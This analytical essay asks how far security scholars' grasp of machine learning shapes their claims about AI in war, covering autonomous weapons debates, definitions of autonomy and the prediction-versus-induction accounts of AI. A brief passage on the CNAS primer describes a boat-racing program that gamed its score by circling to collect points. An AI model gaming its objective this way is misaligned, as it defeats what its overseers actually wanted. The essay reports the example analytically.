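# Technical literacy and the assessment of AI capabilities in security studies

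## What security scholars judge when they write about AI

Security studies is the branch of international relations that deals with war, deterrence and how states gain and use power. Over the past decade, a growing number of security scholars, who work in university departments and at think tanks, have turned to artificial intelligence (AI). They ask whether it makes war more likely, whether it weakens nuclear deterrence, and whether the United States or China will benefit more from it. Almost every answer depends on an estimate of what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do, and few of the scholars who make these estimates build such systems. This is why their technical literacy is of interest. Technical literacy here means knowing enough about machine learning to follow, question and use technical claims about it, without necessarily being able to build anything. It is harder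 to establish whether a lack of technical literacy has led any scholar to a wrong conclusion than whether scholars lack it.

The field is not large. For *TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report*, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2026) tried to reach every international relations scholar at a US college or university and contacted 6,088 people. Of the 934 who gave their main area of research, 240 (about 26 percent) chose international or global security. If the same share held for everyone contacted, there would be a little over 1,500 security scholars. This estimate is rough because the poll was about the war with Iran, which may have made security specialists more likely to answer, and because it left out think tanks.

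*AI IR* (Baele, Bukhari and colleagues 2024), a forum of short essays in *International Studies Review*, reviews what these scholars write about AI. In the opening essay, *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari sort the work into three strands. The largest is about warfare. The second covers law and norms, especially attempts to regulate autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The third is about strategy, meaning the balance of power and how states try to shift it. Two years later, in *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) still found a "prevailing preoccupation" with AI in the conduct of war, and introduced 13 articles on the earlier decision whether to go to war. They see two ways for AI to enter that decision. An automated defense might respond in a way that itself starts a war, or a decision-support system might give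 predictions and recommendations to a leader who then decides.

### What kind of AI

AI has no settled definition. In *Policy Roundtable* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues started from the US Defense Department's definition, "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". The word "normally" is a problem. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) raises the question of whether a task still counts as one that needs intelligence once a machine can do it. All machine learning usually counts as AI, but some AI runs on rules that programmers write by hand, and scholars differ on how much of that to include. Missy Cummings, an engineer who contributed to the 2020 roundtable, did not count drones' automated flight control as AI because it follows hand-written rules.

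Machine learning replaces the rules with examples. Suppose an army wants software that finds trucks in aerial photographs. People first label many thousands of pictures. The model is a very long mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start at arbitrary values, so its first guesses are useless. During training, a program gives the model a picture, measures how far its guess is from the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this millions of times, and nobody has to write down what a truck looks like. Developers then test the model on pictures that weren't used in training. The test is fair only to the extent that those pictures resemble the ones the model will be used on. Models can also learn from raw text or from feedback on their own attempts. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist in the roundtable, gives the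 military example of machine learning that helps analysts classify targets in signals intelligence.

Narrow AI systems are built for a single task. The standard military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched to process the huge volume of video from its reconnaissance drones. Narrow systems can beat people at their task but fail badly just outside it, a weakness Horowitz and colleagues call brittleness. Cummings gives the example of a vision model that mislabeled a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck when they appeared in unusual poses. Its labels included a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled.

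General-purpose models can take on many tasks without anyone rebuilding them for each one. The Pentagon offers several to its staff through an internal portal, GenAI.mil. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The work can be routine, as the title of Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, suggests. The portal had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

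Most of today's general-purpose models are large language models. "General-purpose" refers to their range of uses, and "large language model" to how developers build them. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text to predict each word, or piece of a word, from those before it. Because the next word is already in the text, nobody has to label it, and the training material can run to hundreds of billions of words. In the 2024 forum, Baele gives a figure of about 500 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT. Developers usually then train the model further, on examples and feedback, to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and use tools such as a search engine. Erskine and Miller describe a military case in which Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which it promoted for planning military or intelligence operations and for studying an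 adversary's vulnerabilities.

One product can contain several of these. Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, which every US combatant command now uses. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that it is spreading into logistics, readiness and budget data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists both computer-vision detections and generative AI among its parts. So a sentence beginning "Maven can" is ambiguous, which matters because evidence about how well the vision models spot vehicles is very weak evidence about the language models.

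### Capability and power

"The model can plan a logistics route" is a capability judgment, an estimate of what a system can do now or will be able to do by a given date. Someone could check it by giving the model a map, a list of vehicles and a fuel limit, then comparing its route with one from an experienced logistics officer. "This shifts the balance between two states" is a claim about AI power, the military, economic or political advantage a state gets from AI. Testing the model can't establish this second claim, because the advantage depends on whether the army trusts the routes enough to use them, whether it has the trucks, and whether the enemy has the same model.

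*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of how measures of AI progress relate to computing power and capital, points out that a model slightly better at discovering software vulnerabilities may help attackers, while another that writes better patches may help defenders. Someone might therefore establish that a given cyber skill will soon spread to models built on small budgets, and still not know whether that will help attackers or defenders more.

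A state can also gain power from AI that it only appears to have. Cummings argued in 2020 that a state might do well to act as if it had advanced AI. A warship's visit to a foreign port proves something about a navy, but an AI demonstration may secretly rely on a team of people. Rivals who believe the demonstration could spend heavily to match a capability that nobody has. A scholar who studied only their reaction would have good evidence of a strategic effect but none of what the AI could do.

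### Five judgments in one sentence

Suppose a scholar writes that within five years AI will almost certainly let Norland resupply its island garrison faster than Sudland can cut it off, and that Sudland's threat of blockade will lose its force.

The scholar has to decide which system "AI" refers to, and may picture a language model like the one on the navy's office computers when a narrow routing program that harbor staff have run for years does most of the planning. The scholar also assumes something, perhaps without stating it, about how the system works. If it can only recombine past convoys, it should fail when Sudland tries something new, but if it can work out a new plan from the current situation, it might cope. "Within five years" is a judgment about how fast such systems improve. "Almost certainly" is a judgment about the scholar's own knowledge, and it can be wrong even if the forecast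 comes true. The final clause is about what Norland gains, which is a question of power rather than capability. Faster plans don't help Norland if it lacks ships or if Sudland's planners run the same software.

Knowing more about machine learning would help scholars most in explaining how the system works. It might also help them choose a system and judge the pace, though funding and headlines also influence what people study, and engineers may misjudge the pace too. It would help little in assessing blockades. A scholar who underrates the model and overrates the navy may still reach the right forecast because the errors cancel, so a correct conclusion is weak evidence that the capability judgment behind it was sound.

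Real disagreements are hard to analyze for the same reason. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, between April and June 2026. They asked whether, by 2035, two or three actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced models. Forty-six percent leaned toward concentration and 54 percent toward spread, with only a tenth of respondents near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's error and its size, data and computing power, will hold. Or they may mean different things by the spread of frontier AI. A course in machine learning might narrow the first disagreement but wouldn't affect the second.

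### Officials and scholars

In *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom*, Horowitz and Kahn (2020), security scholars at a university research center on global affairs, judged policymakers, military leaders and congressional staff, the people they hoped to advise. They argued that leaders with little technical training would soon decide what to fund, what to deploy and how to interpret an adversary's progress. Without baseline knowledge, these leaders would not know what questions to ask or how to frame a problem as one for AI, and they might overestimate their own grasp of what was feasible. The algorithms they put into service could then have more errors and accidents than necessary.

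The knowledge they wanted officials to have was fairly modest. It included brittleness, data poisoning (an adversary corrupting the training data), automation bias (relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants), and the idea that AI is more like electricity than like a widget bolted onto a weapon. The article offers little evidence of harm, though. Its chief example is a New York City council member who complained of not knowing how the city's algorithms worked, and its discussion of national security is mostly about what could happen.

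Paul Scharre, a think-tank researcher, made a similar complaint in the roundtable of the same year. He thought AI scientists clearly knew something that policymakers did not, which was how easily the technology failed. Senior leaders had often heard only of the benefits. The fear in 2020, then, was mainly that officials would expect too much of AI.

By 2026 much of the complaint had reversed. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 US practitioners, 87 percent of whom had worked in government or still did. In the open-ended answers, respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. But a distinct group thought current systems unreliable, and one respondent objected to "almost total reliance" on language models.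 Others cited a lack of technical expertise among senior officials, which fits the view of CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while government tries to catch up.

The survey calls for some caution because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and asked what the most significant gap in the community's understanding was, which assumes there is one. A bigger problem is that ignorance does not yet explain much if it explains equally well why officials expect too much of AI and why they expect too little.

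Gaps in officials' knowledge are not evidence about scholars. The main evidence about scholars comes from Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen, who wrote about their own field in the 2024 forum. They see "pervasive simplification" in its treatment of specific developments in AI, and a drift toward "bigger, faster, smarter, better" narratives. This reminds them of early work on cyber conflict, which lacked evidence and reasoned from the supposed nature of cyberspace. Early writers emphasized how hard it was to trace an attack to its source, and thought this created a constant motive to strike first. Later research found that investigators can often trace attacks, given time and resources.

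Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen attribute the simplification to uncertainty rather than to ignorance of machine learning. AI could develop along many paths, autonomy comes in degrees, and adversaries can tamper with models. They believe institutions matter more than technology, so they want the field to focus less on the character of the machines. Their own cyber example could support the opposite conclusion, since someone who knew how investigators trace intrusions might have doubted the early maxim sooner. They also judge how common the simplification is without counting articles, but they know the literature well, so their judgment deserves some weight.

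The only available figures on technical literacy are self-assessments. In the survey by Brandt and Segal, 39 percent of respondents rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI, compared with 73 percent for international relations. Scholars and practitioners of international relations or security were the largest professional group, at 28 percent of those who gave a field. Another 17 percent did AI or computer science research and presumably raised the 39 percent figure, so the share among security specialists alone may well be lower.

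All this makes it plausible that technical knowledge is patchy in both groups, but it doesn't show that any scholar made an error because they lacked knowledge of machine learning. The idea that this gap distorts security scholars' conclusions is a hypothesis. Testing it requires an identifiable mistake and a comparison with people who have the technical knowledge. If AI researchers, or security scholars with technical training, made the same mistake at the same time, the cause is probably something other than technical literacy.

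## Why so much early work was about autonomous weapons

In the 2010s, many security scholars studying AI focused on autonomous weapon systems, and some of their colleagues now think more important uses of AI got too little attention as a result. If scholars chose weapons because they didn't know what else machine learning could do, then limited technical literacy was already affecting the field. Most of the evidence suggests other causes, although it includes one fairly clear technical mistake.

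### From Iraq to Geneva

The debate grew out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the US military used thousands of air and ground robots for surveillance and bomb disposal. Paul Scharre, who served in both wars and then worked on policy at the Pentagon, called this an "accidental robotics revolution" in an interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute. By about 2009 officials were planning robots that would do more on their own. Some of the robots carried weapons, so people at the Pentagon began asking how much of the decision to fire they were willing to hand over to machines.

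In November 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive that defined autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without further human action. The same year Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which argued against "killer robots" and described them in much the same way. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) groups these definitions together because both depend on the relationship between the machine and the person in command, regardless of how intelligent the machine is.

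Human Rights Watch also coordinated a campaign for a ban, which more than 50 non-governmental organizations had backed by early 2015, according to CNAS (2015). States took up the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, and held their first talks in May 2014. Altmann and Sauer (2016), in *Speed Kills*, wrote that an issue had rarely won the arms control community's attention so quickly. But the diplomacy was slow. In a talk on his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre estimated that five years of meetings amounted to about five weeks of discussion, and said that the first year was spent convincing everyone that the subject wasn't drones.

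The delegates needed studies to read, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote one for them, funded by the foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. Boulanin and Verbruggen spent a year on it and compiled a dataset of 381 military systems with some autonomous function, 175 of which carried weapons. They reported that weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were already in service. Most were defensive, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The only offensive kind they knew of was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it detects a target.

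They also found that machine learning in weapons was still experimental. Engineers had trouble predicting how a trained network would react to anything very different from its training data, and often lacked good data on military targets. So the autonomous weapons of 2017 contained very little of the technology that had set off the excitement about AI.

### What Scharre and Horowitz assumed

Among other things, *Army of None* explains why weapons that search for their own targets had stayed rare and why this might change. Torpedoes and missiles have homed in on targets since the Second World War, but normally a person has already picked the target. Israel's Harpy, a loitering weapon, can search hundreds of kilometers for up to two and a half hours and attack enemy radars whose locations nobody knew when it took off. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that searched for Soviet ships in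 a similar way, but retired it in the 1990s. People in the Navy told Scharre that there had been little reason to fire an expensive missile that wouldn't come back if they didn't know where the ships were. A reusable drone removes this objection because it can return if it finds no target.

Jamming is another reason to make weapons autonomous. A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its radio link has to follow instructions written in advance, including what to do if it comes across a mobile missile launcher. Fear of rivals is also a reason. Klare (2018), reviewing *Army of None*, quotes Scharre's view that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seemed to be the assumption that others might. Scharre's worst case was a "flash war", named after the sudden crashes that trading algorithms cause on stock markets. No one has the authority to suspend a war the way regulators can suspend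 trading in a stock. He thought a flash war was more plausible in cyberspace than among ships and tanks, which move slowly enough for people to step in.

The AI in this argument can do little more than recognize certain objects in certain places. A large metal object under the sea is almost certainly a submarine, so a weapon there needs only basic object recognition, though it might sink a friendly submarine. Scharre said that on land, computer vision had trouble even with potholes. He also assumed that machines would lack judgment. When his sniper team was hiding on a mountainside in Afghanistan, a girl of five or six walked around them with some goats and reported their position to the Taliban by radio. The laws of war would have allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but none of them considered it. Scharre argued that a machine programmed to follow those laws would have killed her.

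This last assumption has held up only in part. A current language model that reads the story can explain why the soldiers should hold their fire. It is a different and much harder question whether a weapon could recognize that it was in such a situation from a camera and a microphone.

The argument in Michael Horowitz's article *When Speed Kills* (2019) relied even less on advanced AI. The abstract of a talk on it, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, describes battlefield autonomy as "one possible usage of narrow AI". Horowitz asks how autonomous weapons could affect arms races and the stability of deterrence, focusing on their greater speed and reduced human control. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) summarizes the concern as fast decisions that leave too little room to de-escalate.

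The danger is clearest in a crisis between two states when one has weapons that react within seconds. The other may fear losing its forces before its leaders have met, which gives it a reason to strike first or automate its own response. If both automate, a misread signal could start an exchange of fire before anyone can stop it. None of this requires an intelligent machine. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in use for decades, has a mode in which it fires at anything with the right speed, altitude and radar signature.

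*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Horowitz and Scharre wrote with a third author, warns that fighting at machine speed and trusting machines too much could each lead to unintended escalation. But it adds that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis.

### Three systems on one island

Because so much of the debate was about autonomy, a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how advanced a system is. Scharre (2015) warned against this early on in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, complaining that people used the word for three unrelated things: how much control a person has over the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. He pointed out that a mine and a toaster both work without supervision once set, and both depend on a simple mechanical switch. Two months later he presented the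 same scheme to diplomats in Geneva, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015).

Suppose Norland, the state with the island garrison, defends the island with three systems. One is a set of mines on the beach. Each mine follows one rule, which is to explode if the weight on it falls within a certain range. After the soldiers leave, no human controls what a mine does, and the mine can't distinguish a marine from a farmer or detect that the war is over.

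Norland also has a drone like the Harpy. It flies toward Sudland, compares the radar signals it picks up with patterns in its memory, and dives at the source of any match without a person approving the target. The drone is far more sophisticated than the mine, but it can only home in on radar signals, so it can't find a target if Sudland switches its radars off.

The third system is a language model at naval headquarters. It can read a week of intelligence reports, identify two that conflict, propose three supply routes and write a short program to check the fuel for each. An officer reads its advice and may ignore it, and the model can't fire anything. It is by far the most capable of the three systems, even though it has the least autonomy in using force.

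Norland could change how autonomous these systems are without making any of them better or worse at their jobs. If engineers added a radio link to the drone and required an operator to confirm each attack, the drone would become semi-autonomous but would recognize radars just as well. If the navy let the model's orders go straight to the ships, the model would become autonomous, but its plans would be no better. Sudland could also affect the drone's autonomy, because jamming the new radio link would force Norland to choose between letting the drone attack unsupervised and having it come home.

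Autonomy is still some evidence of capability if one also knows the task and the setting. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that the air and the sea contain few obstacles, so vehicles can navigate there on their own with fairly simple software, whereas most ground vehicles of the time could do so only in places mapped in advance. A robot that drove itself through an unfamiliar city under fire would therefore be impressive. Horowitz (2016) similarly wrote that simple autonomous weapons were already possible, but that a robot that could tell a person holding a rifle from a person holding a stick was still "on the horizon".

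Definitions add to the confusion. The British defense ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent and can choose how to achieve it. Neither the mine nor the drone is autonomous by that standard, but the drone is by the Pentagon's. Two scholars could therefore agree on every technical fact about Norland's arsenal and still disagree about whether it contains an autonomous weapon.

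### How large the preoccupation was

In January 2026, Erskine and Miller complained of a "prevailing preoccupation" with AI in the conduct of war. They were referring both to autonomous weapons and to decision-support systems that recommend targets to people, such as those Israel used in Gaza. They wanted scholars to look beyond the battlefield to "AI in the war-room", where leaders decide whether to fight at all. Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI*, also thinks most research on AI and international security focuses on the military. Neither work reports a count of publications, but both come from people who know the field well.

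Bode gives a different picture in *AI Technologies and International Relations*. She reviewed what international relations scholars have written about AI and found four main themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. She also thought the literature went back further than one might expect. Autonomous weapons are not one of her themes, but her references include work on autonomous weapons and strategic stability, on how to govern them, and on their ethics, so the subject appears under at least three of the four. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since scholars asked varied questions but often asked them about the same weapons.

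Some early work was broader. Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne's *Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) dealt with the effects of AI on strategy in general. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) considered economic and information power alongside military power. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, covered digital, physical and political threats. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (July 2018) covered uses in cybersecurity, intelligence, diplomacy and economic statecraft as well as defense. Anyone who wanted to study something other than weapons had models to follow, so it is harder to argue that the field didn't know of the alternatives.

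### Why weapons

Limited knowledge of machine learning is a poor explanation for the leading authors' focus on autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz's CNAS primer, *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2018), goes well beyond what a casual observer would know. It explains how neural networks learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. It notes that AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that could master chess, Go and shogi, had to be trained separately for each game, because a network that learned a new task tended to lose its ability at the old one. Scharre and Horowitz also knew of an exception, a system that DeepMind had trained four months earlier on 30 tasks in a simulated environment, where practice at some tasks had helped with others. The primer also describes a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle in one spot, where it could keep hitting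 targets and collecting points.

People with more technical training also worried about autonomous weapons. Jürgen Altmann, who worked on *Speed Kills*, is a physicist. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Most of them presumably went back to researching other subjects, but the letter does suggest that security scholars would still have worried about these weapons if they had known more about machine learning.

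The best evidence of unfamiliarity with machine learning concerns diplomats. Boulanin and Verbruggen noticed a lack of understanding, and sometimes confusion, among the delegates in Geneva about what it is and how it works. This may have affected scholars indirectly, since many of them were writing for these delegates. But the delegates were meeting under a weapons treaty, so they would have focused on weapons however well they understood machine learning. The campaigners' moral objection, that a machine should not decide to kill a person, also applies at least as much to simple machines as to sophisticated ones.

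Klare, a professor of peace and security studies, wrote in a book review that once engineers have built a self-driving car it is "not a great leap" to build a self-driving, self-firing tank. Scharre had explained six months earlier why the leap is a large one. Self-driving cars relied on maps accurate to the centimeter, which included the height of the curbs and the position of the traffic lights. An army in enemy territory won't have such maps and may not have GPS either. Klare's claim looks like a real error from limited technical knowledge, though it was a passing remark. But the error is about how quickly weapons would improve, so it doesn't explain why Klare or anyone else was writing about weapons.

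The diplomatic agenda explains more of the early focus on autonomous weapons. It brought funding, deadlines and an audience, and it set the purpose of SIPRI's study. But it can't fully explain the focus, because the Pentagon was already worried about armed robots and had issued its directive a year and a half before the first session of the talks.

Visible hardware came before the talks. Soldiers had worked with robots in Iraq, and a drone is easier to photograph than a program that sorts intercepted messages. Visibility also affects what scholars can research. SIPRI built its dataset from sources including industry guides, company websites, news reports and YouTube videos, which are much better for learning about products that companies want to sell than about software inside an intelligence agency. The later interest in target-recommending systems fits this explanation. Those systems aren't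 autonomous weapons, and they became notorious after journalists reported on their use in Gaza.

The limits of AI in the 2010s only partly explain the focus on weapons. They do explain why so few people wrote about general-purpose models that advise leaders. OpenAI released the first GPT model eight days before the CNAS primer appeared, and it was a research result that no general staff could have used. But they don't explain why scholars wrote more about weapons than about intelligence analysis, where the technology was more useful at the time. By 2017 machine learning was good at recognizing objects in images, and the Pentagon was already applying it to drone video, whereas almost no deployed weapon used it.

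The moral stakes of autonomous weapons put them on the agenda and made them visible, which seems to explain most of the early focus on them. This explanation is partly guesswork for the many less prominent authors, because nobody has measured what they knew about machine learning when they chose their topics.

### What the focus missed and what it got right

Some of the people closest to the debate saw its limits at the time. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the delegates to stop concentrating on "full" autonomy and to consider uses beyond targeting, such as intelligence processing. In 2026 Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* still warned that the focus on fully autonomous weapons could obscure the AI already used in intelligence, surveillance and planning. Commanders keep their formal authority over such systems, but they have less time to debate what to do when a ranked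 list of recommendations arrives within seconds.

Hickey, who works at OpenAI, notes that some research on AI and deterrence deals with particular weapon systems, but finds "surprisingly little work" on general-purpose technologies and deterrence. He thinks general-purpose models create a separate problem, because a model for civilian logistics can plan military supply lines with little modification. A rival will therefore find it hard to tell what a state is building the model for, and counting autonomous weapons would not help.

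The gap is partly deliberate. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, acknowledges the growing concern about large language models in the nuclear domain, but limits the article to algorithms that complete a specific task and sets aside artificial general intelligence (AGI). He is sensibly specific because the meaning of "AI" keeps shifting. But the division has no obvious place for a language model, which can follow broad instructions and take on many tasks but which many people would not call AGI. Horowitz knows the technology well, so he more likely chose this scope to keep the subject manageable than because he lacked technical literacy.

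The early work got important things right. The concern about speed also applies to systems that only give advice, because it never depended on what the AI could do. Scharre's point about jamming has held up too. After visiting Ukraine, he told the Carnegie Council that electronic warfare and jamming were increasing, and that autonomy was increasing in response. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes the same pressure toward weapons that can keep fighting after losing contact with their operators. It repeats a Ukrainian commander's statement, reported in 2023, that his side already carried out "fully robotic operations without human intervention".

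That statement comes from a participant in the war and doesn't specify how many operations he meant or what the robots did in them. It is better evidence that armies will accept autonomy under pressure than that the software is sophisticated. For example, if a pilot picks out a truck and the drone loses its signal for the last few hundred meters, the drone only has to keep the truck centered in its camera image.

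## Machine learning described as prediction and as induction

Scholars could write about autonomous weapons with only a rough account of machine learning, because a weapon that fires too soon is dangerous however its software works. Claims about whether AI can advise or replace a general require a more detailed account. Two articles in well-known security journals offer such accounts, one describing machine learning as cheap prediction and the other as inductive reasoning. Both conclude from these accounts that the hardest decisions in war will stay with people. The prediction account has held up much better, although it also has a weakness.

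### A targeting decision in four parts

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) takes its account of machine learning from economics. Avi Goldfarb is a professor of marketing at the University of Toronto who also holds a chair in AI and healthcare, and Jon Lindsay is a political scientist who had written a book on information technology and military power. They had already set out this account in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an essay for the Brookings Institution.

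They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here has its statistical meaning of using available information to fill in missing information. Recognizing a truck in a photograph and translating a sentence are both predictions in this sense. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

Suppose a Norland drone films a small boat heading for the island garrison at night. The data are the infrared video, a radar track and a list of the fishing boats licensed for those waters. A model compares these data with past cases and predicts an 85 percent chance that the boat is a Sudland landing craft, but this prediction does not determine whether to shoot.

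The judgment is about how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the boat is a landing craft, L the harm of letting a landing craft through, and C the harm of killing a fishing crew. Firing has the lower expected harm if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if p is greater than C / (C + L). If the commander thinks killing a fishing crew is nine times as bad as letting one landing craft through, the threshold is 0.9, and 85 percent is too low to fire. If the garrison is about to fall and the commander thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold drops to 0.5, and 85 percent is enough. The action is to fire, hold fire, or send a patrol boat for a closer look, which produces new data and starts the cycle again.

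The commander cannot work out what C and L should be from video, however much of it there is. This is why Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machine learning to make human judgment more valuable. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Similarly, a navy that could once examine ten boats a night may soon have a probability for each of four hundred, and someone has to decide what to do about each one.

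The effect depends on whether the navy can settle the judgment in advance. An order to fire on anything above 90 percent within two miles of the beach covers all four hundred boats with one judgment. Headquarters can issue it, so authority moves up the chain of command. But if some boats may carry refugees and others may be under a flag of truce, no short order will cover every case, and authority moves down to whoever is watching the screen. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected the second situation to be common in war. They thought even junior soldiers would have to understand local politics, judge whether the data behind a prediction were reliable, and sometimes reprogram the system.

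They also sorted military tasks by how much data is available and how clear the goal is. Logistics and administration have good data and clear goals, so they expected machines to take over much of that work. They left strategy and command, which have neither, to people. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so people and machines need to work together. Their example of a clear goal with sparse data is a targeting error, in which a machine acts on a wrong prediction and hits civilians or friendly forces.

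The boat example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the model could put the chance at 99 percent, the gun would fire at either threshold, and the commander's view of fishing crews would hardly matter. Very good prediction therefore reduces the need for judgment in each case, even as it increases the number of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion holds best where predictions stay uncertain. They had reason to expect such uncertainty in war because combat data are unreliable, but this is a fact about war rather than machine learning.

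### Why command might need another kind of reasoning

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) bases its argument about the limits of AI on the logical difference between deduction, induction and abduction. At the University of Leicester, Cameron Hunter worked on nuclear politics and Bleddyn Bowen on strategic theory and space warfare.

Deduction goes from premises to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Suppose Norland is at war with Sudland. If Sudland's units always keep radio silence the night before an attack, and one of its brigades will attack at dawn, then that brigade's radios will be silent tonight. Induction goes from observed cases to new ones. Sudland's radios have gone silent ten times in this war, and an attack followed nine of those times, so another silence probably means another attack.

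Abduction is inference from puzzling facts to the explanation that would best account for them. Tonight the radios are silent, but the bridging trucks have driven away from the river and there are more campfires than usual. The Norland commander guesses that Sudland is withdrawing and has left a few soldiers behind to tend the fires. Sudland has not done this before in the war, so a count of what followed past radio silences would mislead the commander. The guess may still be wrong, so a sensible commander sends a patrol across the river to check.

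Hunter and Bowen argue that the nature of war demands decisions of this last kind. Machine learning is inductive, because it generalizes from past examples. Neither form of reasoning can replace the other, so more data or computing power would only produce a better count of past silences. They therefore call predictions that AI will make or assist command decisions, whether tactical or strategic, "dangerously wrong". This goes much further than Goldfarb and Lindsay, who expected machines to help with planning. Hunter and Bowen even criticize two fellow skeptics, who had denied that the board game Go resembles war, for not being pessimistic enough.

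They also appeal to undecidability, which they consider the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. They cite a 2019 proof that no program can work out the winner of every possible game of Magic: The Gathering, a trading-card game. War is presumably no easier. But undecidability only rules out a method that never fails, which human generals also lack. A program can outperform people without such a method, as chess programs did long ago even though chess remains unsolved.

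The journal received the article on November 3, 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it online on August 7, 2023. The final version reflects some of what happened in between, with notes citing AIP for Defense, a Palantir product that connects language models to military data, and a 2023 paper on generative models that learn from their own output. But the main argument is about machine learning in general, which the abstract equates with narrow AI. That was already doubtful when the article came out, because language models are built with machine learning but aren't narrow.

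William Barry and Aaron Wilcox, who teach at the US Army War College, have since applied the argument directly to language models in Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, where they quote Hunter and Bowen with approval. They hold that generative AI can manage induction but not abduction, which they define as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". This definition makes the claim harder to test. One can ask a machine for the best explanation of some facts and grade the answer, but if abduction means deciding about the unknowable, it is hard to see what evidence could show that any person or machine is good at it.

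### What training on the next word leaves open

It is fair to call learning from examples induction, but how a system learned does not establish what it can do afterwards. A staff officer has also learned from experience, lectures and books, and can still guess that an enemy's campfires are a trick.

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, and this training favors any mechanism inside the model that reduces the prediction error. Take the sentence "The ship left at six in the morning, held fifteen knots, and by noon had covered 90 nautical miles." A model might predict the 90 because it has stored the sentence, but that wouldn't help it with new combinations of speed and time in other texts. Parameters that multiply speed by time reduce the error on all of these texts, so training may well produce a model that multiplies.

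A model's training objective neither guarantees an ability nor rules one out. Training can produce a shortcut that works often enough, such as favoring round numbers, instead of the ability itself. Finding out which abilities a model has therefore requires testing it.

Later training changes the objective. In one method, people or other models compare answers, and developers adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. In another, developers set tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, the program marks them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. The model still produces text piece by piece, but the probabilities are no longer estimates of what a human author would write next, because training now also strengthens steps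 that work but that no author would have taken.

The best-known example comes from Go. An article in War on the Rocks, an online strategy magazine, recalls the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's 2016 games against the champion Lee Sedol. Go masters first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human players' moves, then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the measure. According to DeepMind, the program estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in ten thousand, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. The move shows that machine learning can produce novel recommendations, which is a difficulty for Barry and Wilcox's view that the algorithms behind generative AI inhibit them by design. Their view may describe a tendency of models that have only learned to imitate.

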